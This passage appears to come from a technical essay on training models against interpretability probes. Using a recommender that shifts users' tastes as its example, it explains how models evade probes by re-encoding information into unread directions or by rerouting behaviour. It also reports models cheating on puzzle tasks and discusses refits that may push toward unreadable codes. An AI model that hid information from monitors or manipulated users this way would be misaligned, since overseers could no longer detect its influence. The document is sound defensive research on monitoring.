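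However, the chatbot now writes only about one plain reply in 22,000, so it gets almost no practice at the behaviour the developers want to keep. Ward and colleagues found that GRAFT can fail for this reason. They try to prevent it by also training the permanent weights separately, either on tasks without opportunities to cheat or with a penalty for detected cheating.

GRAFT can also fail if what the temporary weights learn from detected cases does not extend to undetected ones. In the puzzle experiment, hardly any undetected cheats arose, perhaps because the model already had a cheat that earned reward. A recommender with a large catalogue will probably show some posts with undetected influence from the start, and training on those posts will update the permanent weights too. Ward and colleagues used simple rules rather than probes as monitors, and chose tasks on which penalties were inadequate.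 Their results show that routing can prevent behavioural rerouting, but not how often it will.

### Deleting a direction

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Nanda and co-workers developed, deletes an unwanted direction *w* from the activations during fine-tuning:

h′ = h − (w·h)w/‖w‖²

The model has to learn the task without using that direction, and the developers stop deleting it after training. Nanda cites this work in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* as partial support for his argument about the easiest solution.

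A recommender has no easy acceptable solution if the deleted direction represents its users' tastes, because it needs those tastes to predict clicks. In the two-number model, deleting the direction has the same effect as overwriting it. *a* stays at 1 and *b* rises to 1. When the developers stop deleting the direction, later layers add the two numbers and get a signal of 2, so the recommender overestimates every taste and the probe reads only half of the signal.

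CAFT would work better for user preferences if a separate direction represented the *change* in taste that a post will cause. A recommender could then choose relevant posts without using that direction, but a reward for long-term clicks would still encourage it to recover the deleted information elsewhere.

Ward and colleagues tested the opposite edit, preventative steering, which adds an unwanted direction during training but not afterwards, so that training is less likely to strengthen the unwanted behaviour in the weights. The method reduced but did not eliminate cheating on the arithmetic puzzles, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT.

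### Using several probes

Several probes seem to leave a model fewer places to hide information, but averaging their readings wastes most of this advantage. The average of ten linear readings is

(1/10) Σ(wᵢ·h + bᵢ) = w̄·h + b̄

where *w̄* and *b̄* are the average direction and offset. This is just one linear probe, so the model can lower the reading by changing its activations along a single direction. Penalizing ten readings separately covers at most ten directions. If the activations contain 1,000 numbers, that leaves 990.

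Wehner and Fritz also tried using their ten toxicity probes one at a time, in a fixed order. With this method, 32 to 37 per cent of the model's replies were toxic, depending on the penalty's weight, compared with 36 to 42 per cent when they averaged the probes. The difference is suggestive at best, because each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

Training against more probes can also make a held-out probe less independent. Wehner and Fritz's probes have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.25. If every pair had exactly that similarity, the average of ten probes would have a similarity of 0.44 to an eleventh. A model that lowers its activations along the average direction would therefore lower the held-out probe's reading more than a model trained against one probe would, whether or not its behaviour improved.

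Changing the type of probe may help more. Wehner and Fritz cite Gupta and Jenner's finding that models learned to evade ordinary linear probes, but that probes that focus on selected words or use the highest reading in a text were more robust. Such probes could catch one strong push in a long conversation. But a probe that uses the highest reading would be a poor choice for a recommender that shifts a user's taste slightly with each of hundreds of posts.

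### The dispute over refitting

Refitting a probe during training lets it follow information that moves. Some loss of accuracy would occur even if no probe affected training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed probes through reinforcement learning on a coding task. The score of a probe fitted before training fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint avoided about half of that loss, with the score falling only to 0.792.

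Refitting the probe is riskier when it also supplies a training penalty, because moving information to another linear direction then avoids the penalty only until the next refit. Nanda expected repeated refits to eventually push the model into an encoding that no simple probe can read, while a commenter on the essay thought each refit carried the same risk as the one before.

A simple calculation shows that both can be right. Suppose that between one refit and the next, a model has an 8 per cent chance of settling on the wanted behaviour, a 2 per cent chance of settling on an unreadable code and a 90 per cent chance of moving to another readable direction. These chances never change, as the commenter supposes. After one period, the risk of an unreadable code is 2 per cent. But if the developers keep refitting until the model settles, the risk is

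0.02 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 20 per cent

The chance of the wanted behaviour also rises, from 8 to 80 per cent. If the wanted behaviour is harder to find, with a 0.5 per cent chance in each period, the model ends with an unreadable code 80 per cent of the time.

The dispute therefore depends on whether training finds acceptable behaviour more easily than an encoding the probe cannot read. A recommender is more likely to learn the wanted behaviour if training penalises it for changing users' tastes rather than for knowing them.

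The commenter also suggests letting the gradient pass through the fitting of the probe. Training would then account for the probe being refitted to wherever the information is, so moving the information to another linear direction would not help the model. The commenter acknowledges that the model might still encode the information nonlinearly, but doubts that it would always find a way to do so, since complicating its representations would bring little immediate reward.

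Developers can correct some drift without fitting a new direction. In the models that Bottman and Oblomkov studied, the old probe classified a statement as derivable if it scored above zero. In ten runs that had collapsed into dishonesty, underivable statements averaged between +2 and +13 and derivable ones between +22 and +27, so a cutoff near +18 would have separated the averages. Developers could similarly keep a preference probe's direction and reset its zero point and scale, using people whose tastes they know. This would not recover information that had moved elsewhere, but it would avoid penalizing one new direction after another.

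### A test for removal and rerouting

To tell whether an agent has stopped influencing users, developers need to know what the users would have wanted without it. They can know this exactly only for simulated users. A table could store each user's tastes, and fixed rules could determine clicks and changes in taste, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. If the agent is a chatbot, a language model could write the users' messages from the same table.

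Before training, the experimenters would fit a probe to the change in taste that the agent's model expects from each post. They would also fit held-out probes on other users and layers, save a frozen copy, and set aside a fixed collection of posts. They would then train one agent against the probe and a control agent without it, over several random seeds. Without the control, they could mistake the effects of ordinary training for evasion.

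Afterwards, the experimenters would run each agent and a default policy on identical copies of the simulated users, with the same random numbers. The agent's influence is the difference between a user's final tastes under the agent and under the default policy. The experimenters would also fit new probes and change the activations along the old and new probe directions to see whether predictions of later clicks change.

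| Measurement | Real removal | Re-encoding | Behavioural rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training probe's reading on the agent's new posts | Low | Low | Low |
| Training probe's accuracy on the fixed posts | Same as control | Below control | Same as control |
| Held-out probes' accuracy on the fixed posts | Same as control | Often below control | Same as control |
| Refit probes' accuracy on the fixed posts | Same as control | Same as control | Same as control |
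| Original probe's reading on the frozen copy, new posts | Low | High | Low |
| Edit along the old direction | Changes predicted clicks | Has little effect | Changes predicted clicks |
| Edit along the refit direction | Changes predicted clicks | Changes predicted clicks | Changes predicted clicks |
| Users' change compared with the default policy | Small | Large | Large |

A refit probe that does much better than the original probe is a warning sign if the control shows no such gap. A refit probe's success alone is not a warning sign, because the agent's model may need to predict how tastes will change even if the agent no longer tries to change them. If refit probes also fail, the model may have lost the information or may encode it nonlinearly, so the experimenters should also try nonlinear probes.

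The last row can also distinguish a broken probe from continued influence on users. In Fel and colleagues' puzzle experiment, re-encoding broke the original probe while cheating nearly disappeared. Similarly, if the probe here failed on the fixed posts but users changed no more than under the default policy, the training would have achieved its purpose, but the developers would need a new probe to monitor the agent.

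Real results may mix both kinds of rerouting. If the readings use the same units as the true changes in taste, the experimenters can split the influence that the probe misses into two parts:

true shift − model's reading = (true shift − copy's reading) + (copy's reading − model's reading)

The first part is influence that the probe misses even on the frozen copy, and the second is influence it misses only because the activations have changed. Wong and colleagues compared the same two readings for cheating.

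Suppose the agent's posts shifted tastes by 2 units on average before training, and the probe read 1.8. After training, the true shift is 1.5, but the probe reads 0.1 on the trained model and 1.2 on the copy. The difference of 1.1 units between these readings is due to changed activations, and the probe misses a further 0.3 units even on the copy. That is 20 per cent of the true shift, up from 10 per cent before training, so the agent's behaviour has moved toward influence that the probe is worse at detecting. The experimenters should repeat the measurements during training, because Wong and colleagues saw behaviour change well before the activations did.

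Influence on a few people can leave the average almost unchanged. In the earlier example, large shifts in 2 per cent of users moved it by only 0.1. If the measured shifts have a standard deviation of 1, a test with 100 users has a standard error of 0.1 and could easily miss the effect. With 2,500 users, the standard error falls to 0.02. The experimenters should also look at the largest individual shifts, especially among users with unusual tastes.

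The test's main weakness is that simulated users can be influenced only in ways that someone has programmed or that a language model happens to imitate. One team could build the users and make them susceptible to forms of influence that it doesn't reveal to the team fitting the probes. If developers then use the results to choose between training designs, they will favour designs that happen to pass this test, so they would need to reserve another set of simulated users, susceptible to different forms of influence, for a final check.
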